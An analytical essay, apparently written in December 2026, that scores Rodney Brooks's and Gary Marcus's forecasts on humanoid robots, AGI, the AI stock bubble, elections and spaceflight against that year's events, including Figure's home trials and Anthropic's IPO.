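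The best evidence for learning from human behavior came in September 2026, when Figure tested its next model, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes around San Francisco Bay. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that the robots were working there "without any new training". Their three tasks were tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels.

According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a Chinese report on the test, a trial counted as a failure if the robot only partly finished the job or if a person stepped in for safety. To tidy the living room, for example, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. The evaluation was blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

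Figure also trained a second model with the same design and the same data on the three jobs, but without first training it on Index, the company's huge collection of recorded human behavior. That model succeeded in only 9% of trials. So recordings of people can help a robot a great deal in places it has never seen, which is hard to reconcile with Brooks's argument that companies are collecting the wrong data. The comparison doesn't show that Index is better than other kinds of prior training, because the weaker model had none.

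Figure's result is strong evidence about generalization but weak evidence about dexterity. Brooks's essay quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who had already explained why robots can fold towels. The job needs little force at the wrist, a hand that only opens and closes, and a precision of one to three centimeters. Holson proposed harder tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

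Even the generalization has limits. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny that the model generalizes at all. That seems too harsh, since the homes, beds and towels were new to the robots. But Figure had trained the robots on the same three jobs in other places, so the test doesn't show whether they could do a fourth.

Readers of Brooks's essay also doubted that anyone could collect enough data. One guessed it would cost trillions of dollars and take a century. Figure now says Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, the equivalent of 2,100 people recording around the clock. If that rate is right, quantity is no longer the main problem, but it is still unclear whether the recordings contain the information needed to control robot hands.

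A success rate of 56% is also far too low to be useful. A robot with that chance of success at each of the three jobs would finish all three on only about 18% of visits. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) also describes the gap between demonstrations and dependable housework. Brooks's rule of thumb is that getting from a first demonstration to 99.9% takes ten or more years. But software has improved faster than that in other fields, and the jump from 9% to 56% came from changing the training, not the robot.

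### Where the robots are in December 2026

Counterpoint, a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Ведомости's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) gives its total for the first nine months as more than 38,000. The counts are rough. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a rival estimate of 19,100 for the first half, and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone had shipped over 30,000. Those companies dominate the market, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Tesla's Optimus, which Musk has said could bring in $30 trillion, is due to ship in 2027, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

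Most of these robots don't do manual work. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, breaks down the first-half shipments by use:

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research, education and data collection | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Guiding visitors and shoppers | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

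In the third quarter most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

About 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses in the first half of the year, but many may be in trials. Hale (2026), in *The Jobs Humanoid Robots Are Actually Taking in 2026*, estimates that only about 200 are doing real paid work, mainly moving containers and loading parts. That figure comes from a technology blog and looks low. 杨 reports that the Chinese maker AgiBot has robots working on electronics and car-parts production lines, and that Galbot's robots passed acceptance tests at the battery maker CATL in March.

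Brooks was too dismissive when he wrote in January that humanoid companies' robots had not demonstrated "any practical work". Digit was already moving containers in a warehouse for the logistics company GXO. But he correctly predicted that the meaning of "humanoid" would broaden to include robots with wheels for feet. 杨 describes Galbot's new machine for heavy factory work, a two-armed robot on wheels, under the heading of humanoids.

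In November The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) suggested that humanoids may go to homes first. Hale's *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (2026) reports that the Norwegian-American company 1X already ships a humanoid called NEO to American homes for $20,000, or $499 a month. But Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes NEO as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset. This kind of teleoperation, in which a remote person controls the robot's movements, is much closer to driving a car with a joystick than to the advice Waymo's staff give its cars. The robots in Figure's 30-home test, by contrast, worked on their own.

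There seems to be no reliable figure for how much of humanoids' work remote operators do. In January Brooks said that every plan for robots in customers' homes involved a teleoperator, and that companies also used teleoperation whenever they demonstrated manipulation in person. Without published rates, buyers can't tell how much of the housework a remote operator would do.

### The two laboratory demonstrations

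The dates for two of Brooks's robot predictions have passed, both about laboratory demonstrations. He said nobody would demonstrate a robot completing the last ten yards of a delivery before 2025. A 2019 film shows a humanoid getting out of a van, passing a scooter on a wide sidewalk, climbing three steps and leaving a package on a front stoop. Even if the film counts as a demonstration, it doesn't meet the prediction's original wording, which required the robot to go inside. Brooks forgot to grade this prediction in January 2025, but it was correct.

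Brooks's other date, for home navigation, is harder to grade. Only a demonstration before 1 January 2026 could prove him wrong, so Figure's test in September came too late to do that. If the test counts as the first demonstration, his date looks very accurate. It probably doesn't count, because tidying, making beds and folding towels don't require a robot to climb steps or find its way around a whole house. But the test does weaken his complaint, made two months earlier, that the "homes" in company videos were movie sets.

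The candidates from before 2026 have clearer weaknesses. Physical Intelligence's robots had wheels and couldn't climb stairs. Brooks thought the rooms in Figure's Project Go-Big videos were far tidier than real homes. He praised the navigation of Amazon's Astro robot and Matic's vacuum cleaner, but neither can manage a step.

Four-legged robots are a more serious challenge to the prediction. Brooks excludes small ones because they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful once they arrive. Neither condition appears in the 2018 prediction, which requires only that a robot get around the house, and he had said he was predicting abilities. His better objections are that four-legged robots are wider than people and still slip, which matters because the original wording includes clutter and narrow gaps. The prediction is probably correct, but anyone who can show a four-legged robot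 getting around a wide variety of homes by itself before 2026 would have a good case for marking it wrong.

### What would prove the open predictions wrong

One of Brooks's five 2025 forecasts for the decade through 2035 is about humanoids. He predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be near people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems. He allows that dexterity may improve markedly, so scoring that prediction depends on what counts as "pathetic". The safety prediction is hard to prove wrong because he could describe any safe humanoid as a new kind of system.

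Brooks will probably be right about robot hands for several more years, but how much credit he deserves depends on whose forecasts his are compared with. One humanoid company's chief executive expects humanoids to be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots, and it is easy to be more accurate than that. Other executives were already closer to Brooks's view. In January he cited a December 2025 Wall Street Journal story in which leaders of humanoid companies said that people had overhyped their products.

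The new forecast also casts doubt on Brooks's 2018 prediction that dexterous robot hands would be generally available by the end of 2040. If the hands in use are still pathetic at the start of 2036, companies will have only five years to meet that date. Under his own rule, a hand needs a convincing first demonstration by about 2030 to work 99.9% of the time by the end of 2040.

The original wording leaves many details open, so the tests below are suggestions:

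| Open prediction | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|
| Dexterous hands, NET 2030 | Before 2030, anyone can buy a robot hand that does a wide range of fine tasks, including finding objects by touch |
| Dexterous hands, BY 2040 | No such hand is on general sale by 31 December 2040 |
| Home robot, expensive product NET 2030 | Before 2030, customers can buy a robot that gets around almost any US home, steps included, with nobody steering it |
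| Home robot, affordable product NET 2035 | Before 2035, ordinary households can afford such a robot |
| Help for the elderly, NET 2028 | Before 2028, one robot reliably helps people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing |
| Last ten yards, deployed NET 2028 | Before 2028, a delivery service uses robots that carry packages from vehicles to inside front doors |
| Mouse, NET 2030 | Before 2030, an AI system runs for months, learns from each day and matches mice on tests of learning and memory |
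| Dog, NET 2048 | Before 2048, most people who have lived with both find a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog |
| Six-year-old, NIML | Before 2050, a robot shows in daily life that it understands itself, or understands people as well as a six-year-old does |
| Hands stay "pathetic" through 2035 | Before 2036, a robot in commercial use does most of Holson's tasks about as well as a child |
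| Walking humanoids stay unsafe through 2035 | Before 2036, regulators approve a full-size humanoid of today's stiff, motor-balanced type to walk among people without barriers |

Brooks has already marked the two NET 2028 predictions correct, and he is very likely right about both. But the one on elderly care, unlike the entries on homes and deliveries, doesn't distinguish a laboratory demonstration from a product. In July Brooks took it to mean a deployed robot. Someone who read it as covering demonstrations would have to wait until the end of 2027 to score it, though Brooks says nobody has yet shown a robot that can do even one of these tasks repeatedly.

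In the same post he wrote that his two dates for home products were "in real danger", because nobody had demonstrated the ability in a laboratory. But under the NET label, slow progress makes those dates safer. A robot like NEO could prove them wrong. It is already on sale, so 1X would only need to make it get around homes and up steps without an operator to refute the 2030 date. At $499 a month, NEO might also count as affordable, in which case one software update could refute both dates.

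## 2026: Marcus's list for the year against events

Marcus's list for 2026, published in December 2025, also includes home humanoids. It has "six or seven" predictions, down from 25 on the previous list, and no confidence labels. As of 5 December 2026, he had not graded it or published a list for 2027, so the grades here are not his own.

| Prediction | Grade in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Right for 2026, open for 2027 |
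| Humanoid home robots will be all demo and very little product | Right |
| No country will take a decisive lead in generative AI | Probably right |
| Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI will escalate | Right, but very hard to get wrong |
| People will remember 2025 as the year of the peak bubble | Wrong about prices, otherwise unsettled |
| A backlash will grow, and AI will be an issue in the midterm elections | Probably right |
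| This list will do worse than the last one | Right, if the grades above hold |

The robot prediction has held up, since 1X's NEO relies on a remote operator and Figure's robots still fail almost half of their household jobs.

The prediction about countries is harder to grade because Marcus didn't say what would count as a decisive lead. The strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are a few months behind. A gap of that size doesn't stop Chinese companies from competing for the same customers, so Marcus is probably right. But someone who expects AI to speed up its own development could argue that the lead is already decisive.

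A world model is an internal representation of how things behave, which a system can use to predict the results of an action. A robot with a good one could work out that a glass will fall if pushed off a table, without having to push it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found a company that builds such models. Work on world models was therefore already growing when Marcus predicted that it would escalate, and he did not say how much growth would count.

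As in 2025, the verdict on the neurosymbolic half depends on how broadly Marcus uses the word. *“AI空头”思考*, 龙's Chinese report on a podcast from September 2026, describes Marcus's view that pure scaling had run its course by about 2024. Marcus credited later gains to code interpreters and "harnesses", the software that organizes a model's steps and tools, and traced both to the symbolic tradition. By that standard, neurosymbolic work grew enormously in 2026. His claim about scaling is more doubtful, since Todd judged in October that pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of data, was still producing progress, along with three newer methods.

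### AGI and the year's results

Marcus didn't define AGI in the list. The best guide is still his 2022 definition, which describes it as flexible, general intelligence about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. About two weeks before the list, he wrote in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to* (Marcus, 2025) that he believed AGI was achievable, but not through LLMs.

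The year's results meet part of the definition. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and agents often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This work is certainly resourceful, and it is also reliable because Lean checks every line of the proof.

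The difficulty is the word "general", because most work has no equivalent of Lean and models still make things up when they do it. Making things up was the first weakness Marcus mentioned in September when he listed what machines couldn't do. Programming falls in between, because tests catch many errors but not all. Marcus is therefore right about 2026 by the 2022 definition.

His other example in September was writing novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, one of the tasks in his bet with Brundage. That example is a fair answer to Musk's forecast of superhuman digital AI. But if Marcus uses it to grade his own prediction for 2027, he will have raised the standard far above what an ordinary person can do.

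The 2027 half of the prediction looks riskier than it did a year ago, because AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected. Todd estimates that developments company leaders predicted for the short term took up to three times as long as they said. If the same is true of Musk's new forecast, which he made 16 months before its deadline, superhuman digital AI would arrive between the end of 2027 and the summer of 2030, so Marcus would still be more likely to be right than wrong. This range is only a rough guide, because Musk's own forecasts have often slipped by more.

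### When prices peaked

Marcus began predicting a financial disappointment before he began publishing yearly lists. In August 2023 he suggested that generative AI might turn out to be a dud. He then argued that companies using similar methods and data would end up in price wars with little profit. In September 2025 he called the excitement over Oracle's deal to supply OpenAI with computing power "peak bubble". *Govern or Be Governed* (Zuckerman, 2025) contains notes on a talk the next month in which Marcus explained the psychology. He said people had assumed that systems like ChatGPT would keep getting better, and that Sam Altman's talk of "scaling laws" had seduced many of them.

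In his entry for 2026, Marcus wrote that people would come to see 2025 as the peak, that Wall Street had begun to lose confidence that year, and that the Oracle episode would turn out to be "the beginning of the end". He added that valuations might rise before they fell. These claims need separate grades because prices, confidence and the health of the business can move separately.

The market as a whole didn't peak in 2025. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, closed at a record on 6 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). Nvidia's market value was then approaching $6 trillion. The fall came a month later:

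| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 October | The Nasdaq closes at 27,599.79, a record |
| 5 November | The Nasdaq falls 5.5% to 24,315 |
| 12 November | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 20 November | The Nasdaq is 18% below its record |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang, and its shares rise 31.5% |
| 4 December | The Nasdaq stands at 24,187, 12% below its record |

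The figures for 5 November come from The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026), the one for 20 November from Kotlikoff's *The Market’s Tanking. Time to Rationally Panic?* (2026), and the December level from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026). Chip companies did worse than the Nasdaq. The PHLX index of their shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

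Marcus was right about Oracle itself. By his figures, its shares fell about 61% from September 2025 to mid-November 2026 and 35% over the last six months of that period, so they had already lost about 40% by May, long before the general fall. But he had predicted the peak of a wider bubble, and the Nasdaq and OpenAI's valuation both went higher in 2026.

As a claim about prices, the prediction is a miss. Marcus could argue that "peak" meant the height of enthusiasm, since he said valuations might go up first. On that reading, no share price could have proved him wrong, and he named no other measure.

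### Whether investors lost confidence

Some investors became warier before the crash. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had lost more than half its value in the six months to late October. On the day of the Nasdaq's record, a UBS executive quoted by Xinhua said that fewer companies were driving the market's gains, though she still had "strong conviction in the AI growth story". So investors had turned against some of the companies building AI infrastructure while bidding up others. This fits the idea that confidence was starting to weaken, but the market's record high does not fit it well.

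The fall in tech stocks on 5 November is better evidence. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed it to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. The first two are close to Marcus's earlier warnings. That day Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped".

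*Nvidia's comeback bet* (Condon, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by a third from 9 November and that the S&P 500 fell more than 10% from its recent high. NPR's *What's next after a brutal stock plunge we might have seen coming* (Larson, Schmitz and Robbins, 2026) linked that week's losses to investors' growing wariness of technology.

On 13 November, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the falls in Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave "sure look like a bubble popping". He admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected, and that his sense of the moment "could once again be wrong". Marcus (2026) was more confident three days later in *Game over, man?*, arguing that Nvidia had been acting as a bank for the AI industry by financing companies that bought its chips, and that without Huang it would probably stop.

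The market jumped when Huang returned on 23 November. AP's *Stocks soar, Trump thrilled* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq rose 6.5% during trading. The rebound could mean that investors had panicked about one executive and not about the economics of AI. It is also consistent with Marcus's account, because investors who thought Nvidia was propping up its customers would welcome back the man who made the deals. The recovery was incomplete, since a share that falls by a third and then rises 31.5% is still about 12% below where it started.

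Anthropic's share offering was a more direct test. On 16 November, Marcus said "the critical question" was whether the crash would affect the sale, which was planned for that Thursday and which he thought wouldn't be easy. Anthropic went ahead and raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

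Marcus had written that Anthropic hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion and would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. The offer price implied almost exactly $1.5 trillion, so his estimate was very close. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). That implies a value of about $2.2 trillion, more than the company had reportedly hoped for before the crash.

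Investors clearly lost some confidence in November 2026, especially in chips and data centers. It is much harder to argue that they lost confidence in generative AI itself, since they were paying that much for a company whose main product is an LLM. Marcus also said the loss began in 2025, and the main evidence for that is Oracle.

### Whether the business failed

Marcus's claims about profits are better supported. He wrote in November that OpenAI, Anthropic and the companies that rent them computing power had never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter at Anthropic that he attributed partly to subsidies from Musk. Developing one family of Claude models reportedly cost $10 billion. On the podcast he said that the price of a token had fallen to between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its former level in two or three years. Such a drop benefits customers but makes it hard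 for sellers to earn back what they spend.

He also doubts that customers are getting much for their money. Marcus (2026), in *The markets dropped $2.5 trillion yesterday. What happens next?*, cited a Bank of England study that had again failed to find the expected productivity gains. (The post's subtitle promises five new predictions, but only readers who sign up can see them, which makes them less useful for public accountability.)

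Still, a company can lose money for years without failing if it keeps raising more, as Amazon did in its early days. OpenAI and Anthropic both multiplied their revenues in 2025, and Anthropic now has $81 billion of new capital. Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, reports that even the consultancy Capital Economics, whose forecast is gloomy, expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and to fall only in 2028.

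Marcus hasn't said when the failure should come. In August he still expected "the whole thing to collapse, sooner or later", either suddenly or as a slow fizzle (Marcus 2026, *Two ways it might all fall apart*). The S&P 500 falls 10% from a high about every two years, so anyone who warns of a crash for three years will probably see something that looks like one. Marcus's fellow guest on the podcast, the short seller Jim Chanos, made a claim that is easier to check. He said the biggest cloud companies' returns on new investment had been falling since 2024 and would drop below their cost of capital in mid-2027 if the trend continued.

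### AI in the midterm elections

Marcus predicted a growing backlash against generative AI and "radical deregulation", and said that AI would be an issue in midterm elections for the first time. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by AI investors and executives, had already launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. By May, lawmakers had introduced 1,200 AI bills, which Marcus and two co-authors wrote about in Fortune.

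After the Democrats won in November, Marcus wrote that the AI companies' "free pass" was over. He is not a neutral judge of his own prediction, but investors' worries about data centers suggest they read the result similarly. He was right that AI would be an election issue if that means an issue that campaigns spend heavily on and that affects an industry's prospects.

None of this shows that voters cared much about AI. A committee can spend millions on advertisements that hardly mention it, and investors can worry about a new Congress whatever voters' reasons for electing it. If "election issue" means a reason for people's votes, the evidence would have to come from polls in which voters rank AI against prices, immigration and health care. Marcus seems to have meant the term more loosely, since he didn't predict that AI would decide any races.

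Marcus added that Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI because of the backlash. A prediction worded this way can't be proven wrong, but so far Trump has done the opposite. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that Trump pressed for Huang's return less than three weeks after the election. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said.

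### How prediction markets put similar questions

Prediction markets cover narrower questions than Marcus does. On 21 November, near the worst of the sell-off, traders on Kalshi, where people bet real money, put the chance of a recession in 2027 at 25%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Stock Market Loses $7.5 Trillion in Worst Streak Since COVID-19* (2026). Economic statistics can settle that question within a year or so of the event, but they can't settle whether an episode was "the beginning of the end". The questions also differ in substance, because AI shares could collapse without a recession, or a recession could have another cause.

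The play-money market on Marcus's predictions for 2029 covers two of the same subjects as the 2026 list. Its claim that China and the US will be "basically tied" in LLMs is much stronger than the 2026 claim, since a lead of a few months is not a tie but is not clearly decisive either. Traders put the chance that tall home humanoids would still be demos at 32%, which suggests they expected the robots to become real products within about three years. Even if Marcus is right about the robots this year, he may not be right for long.

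### The prediction about the predictions

Marcus's seventh prediction was that this list would be less accurate than the last. If the bubble entry is the only miss among the other six, his score is five out of six, or 83%, and 80% without the entry on world models. Both scores are below the 94% he claimed for his high-confidence predictions for 2025 and the 87% for all the gradable ones.

The seventh prediction, that he would score worse than 94%, was fairly safe because one miss among the other six would make it true. If each of the six had an independent 90% chance of being right, there was a 47% chance of at least one miss. The seventh also can't be counted in his score, because it would contradict itself if the other six all came true. Marking it wrong would give him 6 out of 7, or 86%, which would make it right, but marking it right would give him 7 out of 7, which would make it wrong.

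Marcus expected a lower score for what he called a happy reason: he thought researchers were becoming more open-minded, which made the field harder to predict. Instead, a wrong prediction about the stock market lowered his score. For the third year in a row, he expected investors to lose their enthusiasm sooner than they did.

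## Mid-2026: Brooks closes his tables, and his overall record

Unlike Marcus, who writes a new list every year, Brooks had carried the same three tables forward since 2018. He retired them on 26 July 2026, explaining that the remaining dates were getting sparse and that many of the technologies had gone in directions nobody expected when he wrote the list.

Brooks will still publish an update every 1 January on self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and he will discuss each remaining prediction when its date arrives. He will also review the five broader forecasts he made in 2025. He had planned more than this, promising in January 2025 a new set of predictions for 2026 to 2036, dense enough to give readers "real meat" to check. The five forecasts he adopted instead have no dates within the decade.

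### Seven grades before their dates

In the July post Brooks also graded seven dates that hadn't arrived. He put one asterisk beside each of the four that were about six months away and two beside each of the three that were 18 months away.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's grade | Could the outcome still differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from part of its area | NET 2027 | Correct | No realistic chance |
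| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | NET 2027 | Correct | No realistic chance |
| Paying customers fly to orbit regularly | NET 2027 | Correct | Only if "regular" is read loosely |
| Suborbital tourist flights leave more than once a week | BY 2026 | Too optimistic | No |
| Driverless taxis serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Correct | Yes, but it's unlikely |
| A robot physically helps the elderly with several tasks | NET 2028 | Correct | Very unlikely, unless a lab demonstration counts |
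| Robots deliver packages inside the front door | NET 2028 | Correct | Very unlikely |

Grading a prediction early saves readers a wait when the outcome is already clear, but trends can change. In January 2023 Brooks noted that US electric car sales had grown 68% in a year. Growth of even 50% a year would have taken them to 30% of the market in 2026, contradicting his prediction. Anyone who had graded it early on that trend would have marked it wrong, but Brooks marked it correct in July 2026.

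Brooks's call about 50 cities is the most exposed to this risk. Waymo has grown faster in 2026 than he assumed, and Stumpf reports that it borrowed $5 billion in September to speed up its expansion. Some of the money will go abroad, since Herger lists ten other countries where Waymo plans to operate, and that spending won't help it reach 50 American cities. Brooks will probably be right, but he had little to gain by closing the question 18 months early.

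Early calls can also inflate a forecaster's hit rate if he closes the likely hits and leaves the likely misses open. Six of Brooks's seven early calls were in his favor, and he left open his doubtful prediction that a city will ban human drivers by the end of 2031. That's reasonable, because a city still has five years to act, and he did close one miss early. But his hit rate in July was probably a little higher than it will be once the doubtful predictions come due. The simplest safeguard would be to check the three NET 2028 predictions again in January 2028, which he hasn't specifically promised to do.

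### Counting hits and misses

The July post gives no overall hit rate, but readers can calculate one from the tables. Of the 53 dates, 19 are on cars, 20 on robotics and AI, and 14 on spaceflight. Brooks has closed 34 and left 19 open, five of them NIML. Of the closed dates, 24 are NET, eight are BY, one is NIML (Hyperloop) and one has no label (the conversational agent). All ten closed dates in the car table are NET.

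By his own grades, Brooks got 29 of 33 right, or 88%. This leaves out the 2032 robotaxi prediction, which he put under "hemming and hawing", and counts the freeway lane as correct because it met the NET rule. The rate differs a lot between the two main labels:

| How the disputed dates are graded | NET | BY |
|---|---|---|
| As Brooks grades them | 22 of 23 (96%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| All in his favor | 23 of 23 (100%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
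| All against him | 19 of 24 (79%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| The fairest grades | 19 of 20 (95%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

Five of the NET dates are open to dispute, including those for robotaxis, venture capitalists, and the first limited taxi service. Brooks marked the venture capitalist prediction as a miss without giving evidence. The first limited taxi service began before his date if the Phoenix suburbs count as a major city.

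The fourth is driverless package delivery in a major US city, NET 2023. In April 2021 Domino's began delivering some pizzas in Houston in a small Nuro road vehicle with no room for a driver. The service comes close to what Brooks described, except that most people wouldn't call a pizza a package. The fifth is the prediction about orbital flights, and its score depends on what counts as "regular".

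The disputes over the BY dates are about whether the popular press had declared the era of deep learning over by 2020, and whether LLMs count as something "beyond deep learning". It is fairest to count the press prediction and the robotaxi prediction as misses, treat the "beyond deep learning" prediction as still open, leave out the investor prediction, and wait until 2028 to grade the three NET 2028 predictions.

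Even 57% may overstate his accuracy on the BY dates. One of the four hits is the academic "rumblings" about deep learning, which Brooks knew had already begun when he published the list. Without it he has three hits out of six. With so few dates, one more hit or miss would change the rate a lot, so it only roughly measures how well he predicts that something will happen.

A commenter in the Hacker News thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, posted by calvinfo, accused Brooks of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering" to make his predictions come out right, citing his treatment of Waymo. The criticism is partly fair for that prediction, but counting it as a miss lowers his overall rate only from 88% to 85%. He also graded himself more harshly than his wording required on the freeway lane prediction, and arguably on the conversational agent one. His high score comes mainly from the number of NET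 claims.

### Spaceflight, where he set more deadlines

The spaceflight table is a better test of Brooks's judgment than the car table, because four of its 11 closed dates are BY claims.

| Prediction | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A private company next launches people on a suborbital flight | BY 2018 | Correct |
| A few handfuls of customers pay for such flights | NET 2020 | Correct |
| Such flights leave more than once a week | NET 2022, BY 2026 | NET correct, BY wrong |
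| Paying customers fly to orbit regularly | NET 2027 | Correct, unless one flight a year is "regular" |
| People next reach orbit on a US rocket | NET 2019, BY 2021 | Both correct (SpaceX, 2020) |
| A second US company does the same | BY 2022 | Wrong (Boeing, 2024) |
| Two paying customers fly around the Moon | NET 2020 | Correct |
| Cargo for later human use lands on Mars | NET 2026 | Correct |
| People on Mars use that cargo | NET 2032 | Open |
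| Mars has a "permanent" human colony | NET 2036 | Open |
| Rockets carry passengers between places on Earth in about an hour | NIML | Open |
| Hyperloop runs regularly between two cities | NIML | Marked correct early |

Brooks got all six closed NET claims right, though one could be disputed over the word "regular", but only two of the four BY claims. In both misses, he predicted the event too early. Boeing's Starliner first carried a crew in June 2024, about 17 months after his deadline, and returned to Earth without them because of technical problems.

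Brooks missed by much more on weekly tourist flights. He had predicted more than 52 a year, but neither of the two companies in the business has flown people more than seven times in a year. Virgin Galactic stopped flying in June 2024 to build new vehicles. That left Blue Origin, and in January 2026 Brooks thought it would probably fly more often that year. He trusted its forecasts because it had been careful with them. Before the month ended, the company paused tourist flights for two years to concentrate on landing people on the Moon.

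In July, Brooks commented that external events happen all the time and usually delay new technology. That is a sensible rule, and if he had applied it to his own 2018 prediction, he would have chosen a later deadline.

Brooks's grade for the orbital prediction seems fair, because he meant a recurring business for private customers. The company Axiom arranged one flight a year to the International Space Station from 2022 to 2025, which someone could reasonably call regular, and Brooks himself called it "steady at one flight a year". But most of the passengers were astronauts whose governments had bought the seats, and there was no Axiom flight in 2026.

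The table has no entry for the biggest change in the industry, the rise in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9. Launches have grown by about 38% a year, which Brooks admits he didn't foresee, and he calls the rocket's reliability and performance "phenomenal". If he had made a prediction about Falcon 9, he would probably have been too cautious. He did make predictions about SpaceX's larger rocket, Starship, and his doubts about it have been right. In November 2024 the company's president said she wouldn't be surprised by 400 Starship launches in four years. Brooks was "quite confident" that this wouldn't happen, and after the first of those years no Starship had reached orbit.

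### Was he "a little too optimistic"?

In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had held up pretty well, "though overall I was a little too optimistic", meaning that things had taken longer than he expected. That is an odd conclusion to draw from a list made mostly of NET claims, which can't strictly be too optimistic.

Brooks's prediction about cargo for Mars shows how a NET claim can be right while the expectation behind it is wrong. In 2018 SpaceX was aiming for 2022. Brooks doubled the time and wrote NET 2026. By January 2026 he could mark this correct, because any cargo arriving in 2025 would have had to leave Earth months earlier, and none had. Yet he wrote that he had been "way too optimistic" and had believed too much of the hype. He now doubts that anyone will land on Mars before 2040 or settle there before 2050. If he is right, his NET 2032 and NET 2036 predictions will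 both be correct, and he expects to mark them "not wrong", but anyone who took them as estimates will have been badly misled.

His misses give some support to his summary. By his own grades, he missed four predictions. In three of them, the event came later than he predicted or still hasn't happened: the second company to reach orbit, the weekly tourist flights and the conversational agent. In the fourth, about investors, it came earlier. If the robotaxi prediction also counts as a miss, two of the five events came earlier than he predicted.

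The NET claims that he now considers too hopeful are more informative. He was more than "a little" too hopeful about electric cars and the freeway lane. Robotaxis, Falcon 9 and LLMs all moved faster than he expected, but only robotaxis could count against him, because he made no prediction about Falcon 9 launches and didn't name LLMs. His summary is therefore roughly right about the physical technologies he chose to make predictions about, but it doesn't describe his judgment of technology in general.

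The balance of labels also affects his score. Suppose that in 2018 a forecaster expected an invention to take eight years, and so predicted it NET 2024 and BY 2030. The result depends on the pace of progress:

| Pace of progress | Year of arrival | NET 2024 | BY 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast as expected | 2034 | Correct | Wrong |
| As expected | 2026 | Correct | Correct |
| Twice as fast as expected | 2022 | Wrong | Correct |

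If nothing on Brooks's list ever happened, only his ten BY dates would be wrong, and he would score 42 out of 52, or 81%. If everything had happened in January 2018, he would score 10 out of 52, or 19%. A high hit rate therefore partly reflects how slow progress was. It is also some evidence of skill, since he predicted slow progress when many executives were promising fast progress. But the 53 dates are not separate tests of that view. If better AI sped up robotics and engineering generally, several of his 19 open predictions could fail together, since 17 of them are NET or NIML.

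In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks set out the theory behind his dates. A new research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the world's economy takes over fifty years of large-scale use.

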